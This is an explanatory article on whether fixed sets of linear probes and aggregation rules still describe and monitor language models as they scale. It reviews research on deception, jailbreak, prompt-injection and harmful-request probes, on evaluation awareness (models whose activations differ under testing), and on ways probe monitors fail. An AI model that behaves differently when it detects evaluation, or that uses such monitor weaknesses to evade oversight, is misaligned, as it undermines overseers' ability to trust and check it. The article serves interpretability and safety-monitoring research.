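# Whether fixed sets of probes can explain neural networks as they grow

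## What probes, probe libraries and aggregation rules are

A probe is a small classifier that detects one concept, such as "this statement is false", from the internal activations of a neural network. Researchers use probes to find out what information a network holds at some stage of its computation. Companies have also begun to run them as monitors that need little compute. Google DeepMind, for example, uses probes to catch users who ask its Gemini models for help with cyber-attacks. Because each probe covers only one concept, a fuller description of a network requires a set of probes, called a probe library, and an aggregation rule that combines their scores into one output.

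*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) notes that interpretability research has typically studied models smaller than those at the frontier, so it matters in practice whether a library and a rule that work on a small model still work on a large one. The answer depends on what stays fixed as the model grows.

### From activation to score

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network passes a list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, each layer reads the current list and adds its output to it. Some layers move information between tokens, while others process each token separately. The list of numbers for one token at one layer is called an activation, written h. In image networks, an activation is the list of numbers for one patch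 of the image.

A linear probe turns an activation into a single number:

score = w·h + b

Here w is a list of weights, as long as h. The product w·h multiplies each number in the activation by its weight and adds the results, and the constant b shifts the total up or down. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far h lies along it. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) states the method's premise explicitly. The concept has to be present in the activations as a direction, or no weighted sum will pick it out.

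Training a probe requires inputs with known labels. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used simple statements, some true and some false, built on patterns such as "The city of [city] is in [country]". They fed these to LLaMA-2 models and saved the activation at the punctuation mark that ends each statement. Training the probe changes only w and b, not the model. Logistic regression, the most common method, converts the score s to a probability between 0 and 1 with the function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). It then adjusts w and b to minimise the cross-entropy, which is the sum, over all examples, of −log(the probability given to the correct label).

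A simpler method is to subtract the average activation of the false statements from the average activation of the true ones and use the difference as w. Marks and Tegmark found that the two methods classify about equally well, but that the difference of averages gives directions with more influence on the model's outputs. So two probes for the same concept, trained on the same data, can have different weights.

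The choice of negative examples matters at least as much, because the data determine what a probe detects, which may differ from what its maker intended. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a probe for politicians. If the negative examples are random tokens, very few of them concern people, so the probe may simply detect people. If the data contain only the names of politicians and other people, the probe may detect political content of any kind.

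AUROC, one of two measures of a probe's performance, is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose a probe for falsehood gives three false statements scores of 2, 1 and −0.5, and three true statements scores of 0, −1 and −2. The false statement scores higher in eight of the nine pairs of one false and one true statement, so AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

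AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so acting on a score also requires a decision threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the same probe flags two of the three false statements and no true ones, so its precision (the share of flags that are correct) is 1 and its recall (the share of positives that it flags) is 2/3. Lowering the threshold to −0.7 raises recall to 1 but reduces precision to 3/4, because the probe now also flags one true statement. The right threshold depends on which kind of error is worse. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold on separate validation data by minimising a weighted sum of both error rates, with the most weight on false alarms on ordinary traffic.

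### Where the method came from

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces classifiers of this kind to two 2015 studies, by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, which predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words). The term "linear classifier probe" comes from Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They attached a separate linear classifier to each layer of an image network and likened the probes to thermometers placed at many points in a machine. On ResNet-50, a well-known image classifier, the probes' error in naming the object in a picture fell almost continuously from 99% at the input to 31% at the last measured layer.

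Alain and Bengio tested for one task at many depths. A year later, *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) tested for a long list of concepts. Its 1,197 concepts came from images in which people had labelled objects, parts, materials, textures and scenes, with colour labels added. For each unit (one channel of a layer), the method takes the image regions where the unit's activation is in its top 0.5% and compares them with the regions labelled for each concept. The unit counts as a detector for a concept if the area the two share exceeds 4% of the area they cover together. This method doesn't require training a classifier. Researchers could apply the same fixed list to any image network and compare networks by how many of the concepts they had detectors for.

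*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) lets users write their own list of concepts. A user collects examples of a concept, say 30 pictures of striped things, and trains a linear classifier to separate the network's activations on them from its activations on random pictures. The vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary is the concept activation vector, which is the w of a linear probe. Kim and colleagues then measured whether a small step along the "striped" vector raised the network's score for "zebra". A random set of pictures also yields a vector, so they repeated the training, typically 500 times against different random pictures, and discarded concepts whose results were not consistent.

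### Three probes and one sentence

Suppose a user types, in French, "Since Lyon is the capital of France, explain to me how to print counterfeit notes there." Three probes read the activation at the last token, one for harmful requests, one for falsehood and one for French. Each could be trained on existing data. The harmful-request probe could use the pairs that Wu and Wei (2026) built in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, such as a question about which printer makes passable twenty-pound notes and a similar but harmless question about stage money. The falsehood probe could use Marks and Tegmark's statements, and the French probe could use the documents in many languages that Gurnee and colleagues used.

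Real activations contain many numbers. The last-token probe that Wu and Wei trained on Qwen2.5-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, has 3,584 weights. The invented network's activations have only three numbers, and h is (2, 1, −1).

| Probe | w | b | Score | Probability σ(score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | (1, 0.5, 0) | −0.5 | 2 | 0.88 |
| False statement | (0, 1, −1) | −1 | 1 | 0.73 |
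| French text | (1, 0, −1) | 0 | 3 | 0.95 |

A simple aggregation rule lists every concept whose score is above 0. Here it outputs "a harmful request, in French, containing a false statement", which is right.

A probe can score every token, not only the last, so rules also have to combine scores across tokens. Suppose the network cuts the sentence into five tokens, and the harm probe's scores are −2, −2, −1, 1 and 2, rising as the sentence gets to the counterfeit notes. Averaging the scores gives −0.4, which counts as no harm, while taking the highest gives 2, which counts as harm. Kramár and colleagues also describe a compromise, which takes the maximum of a moving average where each new value is half the current score plus half the previous average. Starting from zero, this gives 0.94 for these five scores. The same probe scores can therefore add the word "harmful" to the description or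 leave it out, depending on the rule.

Probe libraries used in research can have many more than three probes. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) uses 100 probes, one for each possible object, to read where the objects are after some of them move between boxes in a story. Each probe picks one of seven boxes or "not present". Together, the 100 answers describe a small world, and a reader can check that description as a whole. For example, if a story involves eight objects, the other 92 probes should all give "not present".

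### Coverage and coherence

Coverage is the share of what a model represents or does that the library describes. Suppose the invented network represents ten things about the French sentence, including that it names a city, that it concerns money and that it is an instruction. Three probes that each detect a different one of these things cover 30% of them. Nobody has the full list for a real network, so researchers use something they can observe as the denominator, and their choices differ.

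Bau and colleagues count "unique detectors", the number of different concepts on their list that match at least one unit. They acknowledge that a unit that responds to a sensible concept scores badly if the concept is missing from the list. Another of their tests comes closer to measuring coverage as a share. Human raters confirmed an interpretation for 194 of the 256 units in the fifth layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, and accepted the fixed list's label for 71% of those 194. In the first layer, where units respond to simple colours and textures, they accepted the list's label for 37% of 57 interpretable units. These shares fall to about 54% and 22% when counted against all the units in each layer, so a coverage figure is hard to interpret unless its denominator is given.

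Coherence is the other requirement. Probe readings should keep one meaning across contexts, should not contradict one another, and should fit into one account. Marks and Tegmark report that earlier truth probes failed on statements containing the word "not", and they suggest how this can happen. In affirmative sentences about cities, such as "Beijing is in China", truth correlates with how closely the two names are associated. A probe trained only on such sentences may learn the association instead of truth. A library containing that probe would then rate both "Beijing is in China" and "Beijing is not in China" as true.

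A library can be coherent but cover very little. If the three invented probes never erred, in any language or phrasing, their combined description of the French sentence would contain no contradictions and would stay the same however the sentence was reworded. It would still leave out seven of the ten things the network represents.

Conversely, the rule can fail even when coverage is complete. Suppose we add seven probes to those in the table, so that all ten properties have one, and the input is a harmless French sentence about rain in Lyon with the activation (2, −1, −1). The French probe correctly scores 3. The harm probe scores 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, so the rule wrongly flags the sentence as a harmful request. This happens because both probes put a weight of 1 on the first number of the activation, so French text by itself raises the harm score. Such overlap is likely in real networks, because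 they can represent more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions share space, which is called superposition. Adding more probes would not fix this. The usual way of building a library doesn't prevent it either. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) observes that probing studies typically train one probe per concept and treat the concepts as independent.

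### Three senses of "fixed"

In the strictest sense of "fixed", a probe's weights don't change. A frozen probe keeps the same w and b on the same model while the inputs change, as a monitor in service normally does. Moving those weights to a larger model is harder because its activations are usually longer, and the product w·h needs two lists of equal length. Even equal length would not be enough. Alain and Bengio point out that two separately trained copies of one network may assign entirely different roles to their neurons. The researcher therefore has to learn a map between the two models' activations, and a probe applied through this map is called a transported probe. It is uncertain whether the small model's direction for "false statement" has any counterpart in the larger one.

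More often, researchers keep the list of concepts fixed but change the probes' weights. They refit each probe by training it from scratch on each new model, using the same concept and labelled examples. Wu and Wei take it as given that each new model needs its own probe, and they refitted theirs on 20 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Gurnee and colleagues had earlier refitted probes for more than 100 concepts on seven models, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters.

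When probes are refitted to a larger network, whether the old concepts are still readable and whether the old list still covers the model are separate questions, and their answers can differ. Suppose all three invented probes reach an AUROC of 0.99 on a larger network, but it represents forty things about the French sentence where the small one represented ten. Every probe has improved, yet coverage has dropped from 3 of 10 (30%) to 3 of 40 (7.5%).

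Coherence does not necessarily decline in the same way when a model grows. In the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model, Marks and Tegmark found that true and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" separated along one direction, while statements with "smaller" separated along the opposite direction. In the 70-billion-parameter model, both kinds separated along the same direction. A single truth probe therefore makes more sense on the larger model, at least for these two topics.

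The aggregation rule can also stay fixed while the models and probes beneath it change. One of Wu and Wei's two probe designs smooths the token scores and takes the maximum, and they kept that rule for all 20 models. The main risk is that the numbers in a rule, especially its thresholds, no longer suit the scores. If refitting on a larger model added 2 to every score in the earlier example of six statements, their order would not change, so AUROC would still be 0.89. But the old threshold of 0.5 would now flag all three false statements and two of the three true ones, and precision would fall from 1 to 0.6. So a rule tuned on a small model can fail on a large one, even when each probe ranks its examples as well as before, if the scores lose the scale and spread that the rule was built for.

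### Reading a concept and using it

A successful probe shows that a concept can be read from a model's activations, but not that the model uses the concept. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using data in which the main verb of every sentence was in the past tense. Because tense never varied, it could not help with the task. Yet a small non-linear probe recovered the tense of new sentences from one such network with 82.8% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was 82.9% for the same type of network trained on an equal amount of ordinary, mixed-tense data.

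Much of the information came from the word embeddings, which had been trained earlier on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random embeddings instead, accuracy for tense in this type of network fell to 61%.

A probe can do well even when the network has learned nothing. Alain and Bengio put probes on an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, and its random layers cut the probes' error from 8% to 2%. A flexible probe can also memorise its own training examples. To detect this, Hewitt and Liang proposed training the same probe on randomly assigned labels and subtracting that score from its score on the real labels. Belinkov reports that linear probes tend to do well on this test and more complex probes badly, which is one reason linear probes remain standard.

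A test with random labels detects probes that memorise, but it doesn't show whether the network relies on what the other probes find. Sharkey and colleagues conclude that probes should be used only to generate hypotheses about which activations matter, and that confirming a hypothesis takes further work, usually an experiment that changes the activations and measures the effect on the output. The same caution applies to comparisons across model sizes. If refitted probes score higher on a larger model, the concepts are easier to read there, but the model may not rely on them any more than a smaller one does.

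## Retraining the same probes on larger models

Refitting every probe on each new model is the most lenient way to keep a probe library fixed, because the probes can adapt to whatever directions the larger model uses. A library that failed this test would probably fail stricter ones. Refitted probes mostly pass, because their scores tend to rise with model size. It is less clear how steadily the scores rise and whether they rise by similar amounts for all the concepts on a list.

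### Earlier comparisons

In an early comparison, *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran names such as "Los Angeles" and "Cleopatra" through LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Their linear probes predicted a latitude and longitude, or a date, from the activation at the last token of the name. Between the smallest and largest models, R² (the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for) rose from 0.88 to 0.91 for places around the world, from 0.56 to 0.75 for the dates of newspaper headlines, and from 0.22 to 0.36 for places in New York City.

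The gains did not always extend to new regions. Gurnee and Tegmark also left one US state at a time out of the probe's training data and tested the probe on places there. They measured error as the share of all places whose predicted positions were closer to a place's true location than that place's own prediction was, with 0.5 as chance. When the training data included the state, this error fell from 0.144 at 7B to 0.121 at 70B. When they left the state out, it barely changed, from 0.192 to 0.188. For headlines, however, the error fell from 0.264 to 0.200 even when they left out a whole year.

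In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) retrained deception probes on six models with 1.5B to 14B parameters. Each model wrote arguments for right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, and the probe classified each argument using the activations at its last token. Accuracy was at chance on the 1.5B models and 70–80% on the larger ones, and it passed 90% on a 7B variant trained to reason. However, the small models also wrote worse arguments. An evaluator model classified 66.5% of the smallest Qwen model's responses as deceptive, against 79.2% for the 14B model. Boxo and colleagues filtered the arguments, but part of the increase in accuracy may still come from clearer examples.

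Other work looks for evaluation awareness, meaning that a model's activations differ between a test and ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that evaluation awareness follows a power law in model size across 15 models from 0.27B to 70B parameters. Three choices in the main analysis weaken this claim. It leaves out the Qwen models, whose scores did not rise with size. It measures how far AUROC is from 0.5 in either direction, so a probe that ranks the examples backwards counts as a success. It also uses the best layer of each model, which favours deeper models because they have more layers to try.

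The bias from picking the best layer need not be large. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) probed twelve evenly spaced layers in every model, whatever its depth, and chose the layer using data that were not used for scoring. Picking the layer with the best score instead would have added at most 0.019 to average accuracy on any task, and this gain did not grow consistently with depth. Researchers still have to choose the layer separately for each model. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026), which covers 11 models, reports that the depth at which evaluation awareness is easiest to read changes with model size.

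Probe accuracy can also rise abruptly with model size. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) used probes to read which of several items in a prompt belongs with the one being asked about. In the Pythia family, accuracy was near chance at 160 and 410 million parameters. It was between 0.65 and 0.71 at every size from 1 billion up, with no clear gain beyond 1 billion.

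*Linear Probe Accuracy Scales with Model Size and Benefits from Multi-Layer Ensembling* covers a wider range, 12 models from 0.5B to 176B parameters, and reports that AUROC rises by about 5% for each tenfold increase in parameters. The correlation is 0.81, so size doesn't account for about a third of the variation between models.

### Six tasks with room to improve

Wu and Wei varied model size, model family, task, number of labels and probe design in one experiment. They first needed harder data, because a larger model has little room to show an advantage on an easy task. On 14 publicly available safety datasets, a classifier that used only which words occurred reached an AUROC between 0.70 and 1.00. On half of these datasets, a probe on Qwen2.5-7B reached 0.90 after training on 32 labels.

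They therefore built pairs of examples that differ only in the few words that decide the label. In the truth task, "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" is paired with a false version that ends in "United States Marine Corps". In the sycophancy task, an assistant agrees with a user's claim, and the probe has to detect whether that claim is false. In the policy task, the probe has to detect whether a text breaks the moderation rule shown with it. The other three tasks concern harmful requests that appear on their own, inside a jailbreak (text written to make a model ignore its safety rules), or inside a document that an AI agent reads (prompt injection).

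The 20 models come from five families and are all base models, trained to predict text but not trained further as assistants. Wu and Wei trained each probe on ten numbers of labels, from 32 to a million, with three random draws for each number, and tested it on 36,000 new examples per task. Both probes are linear, but the last-token probe reads a single layer at the last token, while the all-layer probe reads every layer at every token.

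### The size law

Wu and Wei measure probe error, E = 1 − AUROC, which is the share of positive–negative pairs that a probe ranks the wrong way round. With a million labels on the truth task, the all-layer probe's error fell from 0.18 on Qwen2.5-0.5B to 0.056 on Qwen2.5-72B. On a graph with logarithms on both axes, the seven Qwen2.5 models lie close to a straight line:

log E = log A − α·log N

Here N is the number of parameters in billions. Removing the logarithms gives the size law:

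E(N) = A·N^(−α)

The best fit has A = 0.15 and α = 0.22. A is the predicted error at one billion parameters, and α sets how quickly the error falls as models grow. Doubling the model's size multiplies the error by 2^(−0.22), or 0.86, whatever the starting size. Every model in the family has an error within 0.012 of the curve. Measured as AUROC, the same results rise from 0.82 to 0.944 and seem to level off, but only because AUROC cannot go above 1.

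The law has no constant term, so it implies that error would approach zero in an infinitely large model. Wu and Wei also tried two formulas that include a minimum error that remains at any model size. The fitted minimum was zero on five of the six tasks and at most 0.002 on the policy task. This supports the law between 0.5B and 72B, but cannot establish that it holds beyond that range. The probe on the 72B model still misorders about one pair in 18.

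Part of the improvement on the truth task probably comes from larger models knowing more facts. No probe can separate true from false statements about a soldier the model has never learned about. The sycophancy task partly controls for this, because Wu and Wei kept only facts that a 0.5B assistant model had judged correctly. The error on that task still fell by a factor of 0.75 per doubling, which is faster than on the truth task.

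The check is weak, though. To pass, the small model had to accept the true statement in a pair and reject the false one, which it did for about one pair in eight. Random yes-or-no answers would pass for one pair in four, so many of the "known" facts may be lucky guesses.

### The label law

A probe trained on no labels does no better than guessing, so its error is 0.5. With enough labels, its error approaches the floor E(N). To describe the error in between, Wu and Wei compared six standard learning curves and chose a simple one in which the fraction of the gap 0.5 − E(N) remaining after D labels is D₀/(D + D₀). Half the gap remains when D equals D₀.

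They fitted D₀ separately for each Qwen2.5 model. It fell from about 8,200 labels at 0.5B to 240 at 72B, roughly in proportion to 1/√N. Replacing D₀ by B/√N, with one constant B for all seven models, gives the label law:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N))·B/(B + D√N)

For the truth task on Qwen2.5, B is 3,400. With 1,000 labels, the predictions for the 7B and 72B models work out as follows.

| Model | Floor E(N) | Share of the distance left | Predicted error |
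|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.0978 | 3,400/(3,400 + 1,000·√7) = 0.562 | 0.0978 + 0.4022 × 0.562 ≈ 0.32 |
| 72B | 0.0585 | 3,400/(3,400 + 1,000·√72) = 0.286 | 0.0585 + 0.4415 × 0.286 ≈ 0.18 |

With so few labels, most of the gap between the two models comes from the speed of learning, because their predicted errors differ by 0.14 and their floors by only 0.04.

The measured gap between the 7B and 72B probes is wider than the law predicts. To reach an error of 0.20, the 7B probe needed 6,200 labels and the 72B probe needed 480, while the law predicts about 3,800 and 850. The law's predicted error of 0.18 for the 72B probe at 1,000 labels is also too high, since that probe reached 0.15 with about 790. Across all 70 combinations of model and label count, the law's predicted error is typically off by 0.030 and at most by 0.115. The law describes the general trend well but predicts the results for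 any one model only roughly.

According to the law, making the model four times larger halves the number of labels needed to cover the same share of the distance. This is surprising because a classifier with more weights normally needs more examples, and the all-layer probe grows from 21,504 weights on the 0.5B model to 655,360 on the 72B model.

### Uneven gains across families and tasks

Probe error fell as models grew in every combination of task, model family and probe design, but at very different rates. On the truth task, each doubling of model size multiplied the all-layer probe's error by 0.76 in Qwen3.5, 0.79 in Gemma-4, 0.86 in Qwen2.5, 0.89 in OLMo-3 and 0.93 in Ministral-3. Halving the error would take a model 5.5 times larger at the Qwen3.5 rate and nearly 800 times larger at the Ministral-3 rate.

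Some of these slopes rest on little data. OLMo-3 has only two sizes, so a line always fits them perfectly, and the three Ministral-3 models run only from 3B to 14B. To see how much this matters, Wu and Wei refitted the law to short runs of Qwen2.5 models of neighbouring sizes. With three sizes, α ranged from 0.10 to 0.28. With two, it ranged from −0.08 to 0.57, so in one case error rose with size. The larger of two neighbouring models can also need more labels. To reach an error of 0.15, the 7B model needed 16,000 labels, while the 3B model needed only 8,500. The slope settled once the largest model in a run was about ten times the size of the smallest.

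The results also differ between tasks, as this table shows for the all-layer probe on Qwen2.5. Its last two columns give the number of labels needed to reduce the error to 0.10.

| Task | Error multiplied by, per doubling | Labels needed at 7B | Labels needed at 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 0.75 | 920 | 120 |
| Sycophancy | 0.75 | 3,000 | 780 |
| Truth | 0.86 | not reached | 2,900 |
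| Jailbreak | 0.87 | not reached | 20,000 |
| Prompt injection | 0.88 | 8,200 | 1,300 |
| Policy violation | 0.89 | 220,000 | 88,000 |

The size law fits policy violation worst, with an average miss of 0.016 compared with 0.010 or less on the other tasks. Wu and Wei suspect the cause is the labels, which mix human votes, listed categories and the outputs of other models. In Gemma-4, the policy probe barely improves with size, since each doubling of model size multiplies its error by 0.97. The label law's largest typical miss is 0.045, on prompt injection, and its largest single miss is 0.122, on plain harmful requests.

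Because of these differences, the probes in a library improve at different rates. Harm and policy probes trained with the same 1,000 labels would already differ in reliability on a 7B model. On a 72B model, the harm probe's error would be well below 0.10, while the policy probe's would still be above 0.20. An aggregation rule that weights both equally would be wrong at either size, and the right weights would change as the model grew.

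### Forecasting the next model

A regular trend is useful if it predicts probe performance before anyone collects labels for a new model. For probes with the most labels, Wu and Wei fitted the size law to the three or more smallest models in a family and predicted the error on the next size up. Of 72 predictions in three families, 72% were within 0.02 of the measured error and 97% were within 0.05. When they instead extended a straight line through the two largest models in the fit, 54% were within 0.02.

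An error margin of 0.02 is generous when many of the errors being predicted are below 0.1. The size law's predictions were within 25% of the true error in 72% of cases, compared with 49% for predictions that assumed the next model would have the same error as the last. The law is therefore more accurate than this crude guess, but neighbouring models are similar enough that the guess is often close. Predicting a whole learning curve, from 32 labels up, is harder, and only 47% of those predictions were within 0.02.

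The advantage over assuming no change grows with the gap in model size. When Wu and Wei used the three smallest Qwen2.5 models to predict the error at 32B and 72B, 68% of the predictions were within 0.02, compared with 23% for assuming no change from the 3B model.

The laws can also help people decide whether to reach a target error by adding labels or by using a larger model. Wu and Wei compared the two options by the product of parameters and labels, and tested 45 cases in which one option's product was at least twice the other's. Using the laws led to the option with the smaller product in 73% of cases, compared with 58% for a simple rule of moving to a larger model once the current learning curve flattens. Only someone who can decide which model to monitor has this choice, and the answer would change if labels cost more than computation.

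The models companies deploy differ in two ways from the models used for these forecasts. First, deployed models have further training after the base stage. The last-token truth probe had a lower error on Qwen2.5's assistant versions than on the base models at every size. Laws fitted to the base models overestimated the error in all 56 measurements, by 0.084 on average. A law of the same form still fit, but its constants had to be refitted.

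Second, many frontier systems are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, so it is unclear whether N should be the total or the active count. For a Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, the size law predicts an error of 0.028 from the total count and 0.089 from the active count. The measured error was 0.044.

### The better probe design depends on size and labels

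Keeping a library fixed could also mean keeping its probe design. Neither the last-token probe nor the all-layer probe is always better, so keeping one design over a wide enough range would be a mistake. On the truth task with few labels, the last-token probe did better on every Qwen2.5 model, by as much as 0.28 AUROC on the 72B model with 32 labels. At 7B, the all-layer probe has 28 times as many weights to learn as the last-token probe.

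The all-layer probe overtook it at 10,000 labels on the 14B, 32B and 72B models and at about 32,000 on the four smaller ones. With a million labels, the all-layer probe led by 0.08 on the 0.5B model but by less than 0.005 on the two largest, so even a team with plentiful labels gains almost nothing from the all-layer design on a large model.

Using only the models up to 14B, Wu and Wei predicted that the two designs would cross at 9,300 labels on the 32B model. The measured curves crossed at 9,100. The last-token probe learns more gradually, so its label law needs an extra exponent g on the terms B and D√N, where g is 0.61 on Qwen2.5. Over 200 random combinations of model and label count on all six tasks, choosing a design with the laws gave the better one, or one within 0.005 of it, in 82% of cases. Always switching at 10,000 labels did so in 68%.

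Probe design also affects how much larger models seem to improve. On the same Qwen2.5 models and truth task, each doubling of model size multiplies error by 0.86 with the all-layer probe and by 0.82 with the last-token probe. The last-token probe has higher error on the smallest models and catches up as they grow. The slope depends on both the model family and the probe design, so slopes from studies with different probes aren't directly comparable.

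### Size, width and training

A larger model usually has more layers and longer activations, and either could help a linear probe even if the model represents a concept no more clearly. More layers don't explain the trend. Three pairs of models in the experiment differ in size but have the same number of layers, such as Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7B, which have 28 each. Wu and Wei found that, across the six tasks, the all-layer probe's error fell from the smaller to the larger model in these pairs by as much, on average, as the size law predicts.

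Activation length is harder to separate from size, because the two grow together. Across families, it predicted the all-layer probe's error about as well as the parameter count did, and better on the truth task. But length alone does not determine the error, because training also reduces it in a model whose width and depth are fixed. When Wu and Wei probed OLMo-3-7B at several points in its training, the last-token probe's error fell from 0.286 after 10,000 steps to 0.151 at the end of the first training stage, and to 0.111 in the released model. Gurnee and Tegmark had suspected that training mattered when their probes did much better on LLaMA-2 than on Pythia, which had trained on about a seventh as much text.

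Scale in these comparisons includes the amount of training as well as the number of parameters. A library that works well on one 7B model may work much worse on another that has had less training.

The layer to probe also changes with model size. On the truth task, the best single layer was always between 64% and 80% of the way through Qwen2.5, which meant layer 16 of 24 in the smallest model and layer 64 of 80 in the largest. Relative depth was therefore a good starting point for this concept, but the results on evaluation awareness suggest that it won't be for every concept.

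A concept may also have more than one direction that a probe can use. Boxo and colleagues trained a deception probe, removed its direction from the activations, trained another on what was left, and repeated this until accuracy fell to chance. They found about 20 usable directions in the 3B model and nearly 100 in the 14B model. A probe retrained on a larger model can therefore score well but use a different direction from the original probe, and so perhaps detect a different aspect of the concept.

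### Familiar concepts, familiar examples

Wu and Wei chose all six concepts in advance, so their laws don't measure how much of the larger model the library covers. Longer lists of concepts have the same limitation. Gurnee and colleagues probed for features ranging from the programming language of a source file to a person's occupation, but people chose those features too.

The test examples also resemble the training examples. In the three harm tasks, the test requests are new, but people or models wrote them in the same way as the training requests, and the jailbreak templates come from the same pool. The truth and sycophancy tasks are somewhat stricter, because their test sets use kinds of fact that never occur in training. For instance, a probe might be trained on statements about birthplaces and tested on statements about spouses. But every statement still follows a short template, and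 some contain clues. For statements about given names, a classifier given only the text reaches an AUROC of 0.85, presumably because a name like "Genichi Kawakami" reveals the answer.

Wu and Wei did not test probes on data of a different kind from their training data, such as a new writing style or a longer conversation, so the size law may not hold for such inputs. For changes of style, varied training data may matter more than size. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), deception probes trained on varied styles reached an average AUROC of 0.979 at 4B parameters and 0.983 at 27B on styles absent from their training data.

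## Carrying a probe from a small model to a large one

Carrying the small model's probe over to the large model would avoid the need for new labels, which refitting requires for every new model. It is also a stricter test of whether a probe library still works as models grow, because a transported probe works only if the small model's direction has a counterpart in the large one. The probe's weights and the list of concepts stay fixed, and only a map between the two models' activations is added.

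### Why the weights need a map

A probe for Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 weights, so it can't be applied directly to an activation of Gemma 2 9B, which has 3,584 numbers. Even when the lengths match, each model has its own basis, so a direction from one means little in the other.

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, showed this with steering vectors. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations while it generates text, to push the output towards a concept such as happiness. Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have activations of equal length, so Huang and colleagues could add one model's vectors directly to the other's activations. They measured how much probability the model gave to the answer that matched the concept. In 10 of 14 tests, this was lower than with no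 steering, and most results were close to 50%, the same as guessing between two answers. When they passed the vectors through a fitted map first, the probability rose in 12 of the 14.

A map may be unnecessary when one model descends from the other. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) applies a base model's probe unchanged to the same layer of its distilled successors and reports that the probe still works. But those successors are the same size as the base model, so the result doesn't show whether a probe would transfer to a larger one.

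### A map from three dimensions to two

To build a map, researchers run both models on the same text and save a pair of activations for each token, one from each model. They usually pair layers at a similar relative depth. Then they look for an affine map, which consists of a matrix M and an offset m, that turns the large model's activation into the small model's:

h_small ≈ M·h_large + m

This step needs text but no concept labels. Suppose the large model's activations have three numbers, the small model's have two, and four tokens give these pairs:

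| Token | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 4 | (0, 0, 1) | (−1, −1) |

Token 1 gives the offset, and the other three tokens show what each number in the large activation contributes. If the large activation is (h₁, h₂, h₃), the small one is (h₁ + h₂ − 1, h₂ − h₃). Real pairs never fit an affine map exactly, so researchers use far more tokens and choose M and m to minimise the total squared difference between the mapped large activations and the actual small ones.

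Suppose the small model has a falsehood probe with w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5, and a new sentence produces the activation (1, 2, 1) in the large model. The map turns this activation into (2, 1), and the probe's score is 4 − 1 − 0.5 = 2.5, so the probe flags the sentence as false.

Substituting the map into the probe's formula gives the same result in one step:

2(h₁ + h₂ − 1) − (h₂ − h₃) − 0.5 = 2h₁ + h₂ + h₃ − 2.5

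The transported probe is therefore an ordinary linear probe on the large model, with weights (2, 1, 1) and constant −2.5. In general, its weights are Mᵀw, where Mᵀ is M with rows and columns exchanged, and its constant is w·m + b. Once researchers compute these, they no longer need the small model.

The map also loses information. The large model's activations (1, 2, 1) and (0, 3, 2) both map to (2, 1), as does every other activation that differs from them by a multiple of (−1, 1, 1). If the large model represents sarcasm only along that direction, no probe carried through this map can detect it. Between the two Gemma models, a map from 3,584 numbers to 2,304 must lose at least 1,280 dimensions. In a real network, a concept may lie only partly in the lost dimensions, and a carried probe would then still detect it, but less accurately.

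### When a probe transfers exactly

Lee and Kondor (2026) proved a theorem in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* on when this kind of transfer is exact. They consider two models that read the same inputs, each with its own set of linear probes. A probe assigns a score to every input, and they treat that assignment as the concept. A model's concept family is the set of all concepts its probes can produce.

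Their Theorem 3.3 has two main assumptions. The first is that the two models have the same finite-dimensional concept family, so every probe on either model has a counterpart on the other that gives the same score on every input. The second is that only the probe whose weights are all zero scores zero on every input. This rules out redundant probes, because two different probes in a set can't then give the same scores on every input.

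Under these assumptions, both models' activations map linearly to one shared space, which Lee and Kondor write as C\*. For a library of k independent concepts, a point in this space amounts to a list of k scores. When both models are given the same sentence, their activations map to the same point. Each model's map discards exactly the directions that don't affect any of its probes.

The worked example fits this description if we leave out the offset. Let the small model's two concepts be the two numbers in its activation. The large-model probes that give the same scores have weights (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, −1), and the discarded direction is (−1, 1, 1).

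A corollary lets researchers carry a probe from the small model to the large one. They write the small model's probe as a combination of the shared scores and apply the same combination to the large model's probes. For the falsehood probe, the coefficients are 2 and −1, so its weights on the large model are 2·(1, 1, 0) − (0, 1, −1) = (2, 1, 1), as before.

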